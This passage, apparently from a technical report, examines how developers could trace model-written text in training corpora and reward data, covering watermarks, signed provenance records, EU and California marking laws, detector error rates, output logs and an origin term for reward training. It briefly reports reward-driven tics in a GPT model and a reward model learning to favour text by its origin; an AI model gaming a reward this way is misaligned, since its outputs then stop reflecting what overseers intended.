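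A watermark needs places in the text where several words would do equally well. Anthropic notes that the mark is sparse in factual passages and usually in code, where often only one word is right. The same is probably true of mathematics, the subject of all the web text in Fan and colleagues' main experiments. Watermarks would help less with a reward learned from such pages than with one learned from essays or product descriptions.

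The mark is also weak when Claude only corrects somebody's grammar, because the person chose nearly all the words. This is useful here because the mark gets stronger with the number of words the model chose, and those words carry its habits into the corpus. But a chatbot can insert a single stock phrase into a person's draft without leaving a detectable mark.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta that can locate the machine-written passages in documents that mix human and AI text. The watermark is also "radioactive", meaning that a model trained on watermarked output picks up a detectable trace of it. A developer could use this to check whether a new model had learned from a particular older one, even without a record of where each page came from. Finding the trace would be direct evidence that text had passed from one round to the next.

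Critics say a watermark must make text worse because it influences word choice, but the evidence is mixed. Sander and colleagues found no perceptible difference in 6,000 comparisons across five languages, and Google DeepMind found no significant change in users' ratings of its Gemini chatbot. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), however, cites research in which watermarking made models less truthful, safe and helpful. The methods differ, so both findings could be right. None of this research measured how watermarked text affects a reward model trained on it. Such a model could learn to favour the watermark's pattern if only the chosen texts carried it.

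### Signed records attached to a file or page

Under C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a file carries a signed record of where it came from. The signature reveals any later change to the record. The record can name the exact tool and time, which a watermark usually can't. However, it is attached to the file, so it is lost when someone pastes a paragraph into a new page.

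A second obstacle is that developers extract the main text of a crawled page and discard the rest, including most of the code where a site could store a record of the text's origin. A crawler would have to read the record before extraction and save it with the text. Corpora generally already keep a page's address and crawl date, so adding another field would be easy.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes such a record for the whole web. Pages would declare where their content came from, what it derives from and how much human oversight it had. Site owners could lie in these declarations, and a signature proves who made a declaration but not that it is true. They may even have a reason to lie, since the language models in Haverals and Martin's study rated a passage higher when the label credited it to a person.

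### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a form that machines can detect. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, gave systems already on the market until 2 December, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). That grace period has ended. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

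A code of practice describes how to comply. Signing is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, but providers must mark their output whether or not they sign. Most content needs at least two kinds of mark. Ordinary text needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata, and very short passages are exempt. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

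Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the section for providers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI were not on the European Commission's published list as of September 2026. Models with downloadable weights are a harder problem than missing signatures, because anyone running one on their own computer can usually switch off a watermark that works by choosing among likely words.

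California's rules do less for text. The California AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden origin marks in images, video and audio, but not in text. An amendment signed in October 2025 moved the act's start to 2 August 2026. A separate state law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including when they collected it and whether they used synthetic data. An outsider can learn from the summary that η is above zero, but not how large it is.

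The European marks can survive crawling because a watermark is in the words, which extraction keeps. A visible label at the top of an article may not survive, and Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that a fully AI-written article can appear without one. The separate duty to label published text exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. This exception makes sense for readers but not for somebody tracking wording, because review may remove errors while leaving a stock phrase in place.

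A watermark that survives the crawl helps only if the developer who collects the text can detect it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, all 19 Claude models it lists now watermark their text, although for six older ones the watermark may be missing if a customer changes certain settings. Detection is still in private preview for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. These groups don't include rival companies that want to clean their training data.

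Access to watermark detectors may improve after 2 February 2027, when the code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires providers to make their detectors work together. Providers may, for example, use a shared interface that sends each query to the right detector. Checking billions of pages this way may be impractical, but the datasets used to train many reward models are small enough to check in full. For text, though, the code lets providers restrict detection to verified experts.

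The marks also came late. Most model-written text from between late 2022 and August 2026 is unmarked, and a later law cannot add marks to it. The 24% that Visokay and colleagues measured in August 2026 consists largely of such text. Its date cannot prove that a person wrote it, and it predates the marking rules, so a developer who wants to find it has to rely on a detector.

### How much a detector removes

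Suppose a share s of a corpus is model-written, and a filter removes a fraction c of that text and a fraction f of the human text. The model-written share of what remains is

s(1 − c) / (s(1 − c) + (1 − s)(1 − f))

When s is 24%, a filter that removes 90% of model-written text and 1% of human text reduces the model-written share to about 3%. The table also shows the effect on a stock phrase that appears in 1% of human texts, if selection multiplies its odds by five in each round (a bonus of about 1.6 points). For simplicity, the table assumes that all the model-written text comes from this loop and has gone through that selection.

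| Model-written text caught | Human text wrongly dropped | Model-written share left | Share of texts with the phrase in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 24% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| 72% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 1% | 3.1% | 1.1% |

A phrase whose odds grow fivefold spreads widely only if the synthetic share is above one fifth, and even the filter that misses half of the model-written text brings the share below that. With a bonus of five points, the limit is below 1%, and none of the filters would bring the share that low.

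The filter that catches 72% of model-written text has the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured for Open Pangram on English text. Error rates can be far higher for other detectors and languages. Binoculars caught only 15.1% of non-English model-written texts, so the researchers did not use it on non-English pages. At that rate, filtering with it would lower the model-written share of those pages only from 17% to about 15%.

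Paraphrasing can defeat a detector almost completely. In 2023, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues built a language model that paraphrases text and tested it against DetectGPT, a leading detector at the time. At a 1% false positive rate, paraphrasing cut the detection rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. A filter that caught so little would only reduce the 24% to about 23%. Detectors have improved since, but their high reported detection rates on unaltered chatbot text are still a poor guide to how well they detect paraphrased text.

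A detector's mistakes are also systematic. It relies on habits typical of chatbots, so it tends to miss model-written text that lacks them and drop human text that has them. This may help with an obvious habit, because the filter removes text with that habit whoever wrote it. A subtler habit, such as a tendency to hedge, may remain in the model-written text that the detector misses.

### A developer's log of its own outputs

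A developer can save a record with every answer it generates for training, listing the prompt, the date, the versions of the policy and reward model, the score, and whether anyone selected the answer. These records give the exact value of η for the next dataset and much of the data needed to estimate ε.

If OpenAI had kept such a log, with the reward's version stored beside each answer, it could have counted how many of GPT-5.5's goblin examples came from answers that the Nerdy reward had scored.

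A company can also use a log of its model's outputs to recognize them in text from outside the company. Krishna and colleagues stored 15 million outputs of a language model and searched them for the closest match in meaning to each new text. The search identified 80% to 97% of paraphrased outputs while wrongly matching 1% of human texts. Paraphrasing that evades a detector often doesn't prevent a match, because the rewritten text keeps the meaning of the stored output.

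A log of a popular chatbot's answers would hold far more than 15 million entries, and false matches become more likely as the log grows. The chatbot's conversations are also private, so a company would need permission to store them or a way to store fingerprints instead of text. The log also covers only the company's own models, so it can interrupt the path from the company's old reward model to its new one, but not paths through competitors' models.

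The law does little to encourage such logs. The first draft of the European code required logging "where necessary", but Freshfields notes that the final version makes it optional. The law firm PLMJ explains that logging suits text better than pictures or sound, but doesn't meet the Act's requirements on its own. The rules exist to help people recognise AI content when they see it, which a private log doesn't do.

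### Rewards need a record for both sides of each pair

Cleaning the corpus may be enough for pretraining, but cleaning only one side of the pairs can make a reward worse. For example, a developer might start with 24% model-written text on both sides, then clean one side with the filter that catches 90% of it and wrongly drops 1% of human text.

| Side that the developer filters | Model-written share of chosen texts | Model-written share of rejected texts | Bonus for model-written text |
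|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24% | 24% | 0 |
| Both | 3.1% | 3.1% | 0 |
| Chosen only | 3.1% | 24% | −2.29 |
| Rejected only | 24% | 3.1% | +2.29 |

The shift is log((1 − c)/(1 − f)), whatever share of the web is model-written. Developers can easily make the mistake of filtering only the chosen side, because they naturally take more care over the examples of good text. This heavily penalizes anything that reads like a model's writing, including its good qualities. Li and colleagues' scorer, trained to prefer captions written by people to those written by its policy, shows how badly that can turn out.

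The safest pairs contain either two texts written by people or two outputs from the same version of a model. AI text can make up equal shares of the preferred and rejected texts overall but unequal shares within a subject, so a developer with a record of each text's origin should check the balance subject by subject. For old pairs without records, a developer can use a detector instead, as long as its errors are similar for preferred and rejected texts.

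The record should also include the method used to build each pair. Li and colleagues split one set of edited captions by whether CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, could detect the edit, and trained a scorer on each part. The two scorers did about equally well on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at spotting captions that described things not in the picture. A developer with only the benchmark scores could not have told the scorers apart.

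### Whether the judges used a chatbot

Labels can also come from AI systems, because the people who compare texts may ask a chatbot which is better. The reward model then learns the chatbot's preferences as if they were human judgements. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West had crowd workers summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up, the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use a language model and made copying text harder.

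Those workers were writing summaries, and people have more reason to use a chatbot for that than for choosing between two texts. The figures are also three years old, and chatbots are now much more widely used. The figures are therefore a reason to check for affected labels, but we can't use them to estimate how many there are today.

A modest amount of such help can change a reward. In Laurito and colleagues' comparison of product descriptions, people chose GPT-4's version 36% of the time, and the model that favoured it least chose it 77% of the time. If a third of the supposedly human labels came from that model, about 50% of all labels would favour GPT-4's version, and the reward penalty of 0.6 implied by people's own choices would disappear. If 46% of the labels came from it, the reward would favour model-written text by 0.2.

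Developers can ask judges to report any help from a chatbot and can have some of them work where no chatbot is available. They can also mix in test pairs on which people and models are known to disagree, such as Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs on jargon and vagueness. If judges who could use a chatbot choose the responses with jargon much more often than judges who couldn't, a chatbot is probably making some of the choices. Developers can keep everyone's work as long as they record how the judge made each label.

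### The cost of throwing text away

The filter that leaves 3% of model-written text also discards about 22% of the corpus, and some of the discarded text is good. Yu and Xiong's rewritten web pages improved the language models trained on them. Li and colleagues also got useful rewards from their policies' own output. They had the policy write several captions for each picture, used automatic checks to label which were accurate, and retrained their scorer on the results. The captions the retrained scorer selected mentioned absent objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the policy's ordinary captions did. The labels came from outside the reward, which helps explain why model-written text did no harm here.

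The same filter would also remove about 25% of pages from the least central sites, where small businesses and local groups publish, but only 11% from the most central ones. A reward model trained on the remaining pages would learn more from large institutions. Many of the removed pages would be ones that people had planned, corrected and approved, using a chatbot to write the sentences.

These objections are strong against deleting text but weak against recording where it came from. A developer with records can put model-written text on both sides of a pair or give it less weight. Another option is to add a term for origin to the Bradley–Terry loss:

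loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + c × (o(chosen) − o(rejected)))

Here o is 1 for a model-written text and 0 for a human one, and the developer fits the number c together with the reward. If the training penalises large scores, as Fan and colleagues' does, any constant advantage of model-written text goes into c, because c carries no penalty. The developer then drops c when using the reward. If models wrote 95% of the chosen texts and 24% of the rejected ones, c would absorb the whole bonus of 4.10.

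This correction also removes real differences in average quality, because c absorbs them. If the model-written texts in the data are clearer on average, the reward no longer reflects that advantage, though it can still learn what makes one model-written text clearer than another. The correction also doesn't account for habits that matter only within one subject, or that some models have and others lack. For those, the record has to include which model was involved, not just that one was.

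If the record also named the reward, a developer could undo a mistake. OpenAI filtered its training data for creature words, but with a log it could have found and set aside every answer that the Nerdy reward had shaped, including any with tics nobody had noticed yet. Copies already on the web would be harder to identify, because a watermark shows at most that a company's model probably helped write the text, not which reward trained the model.
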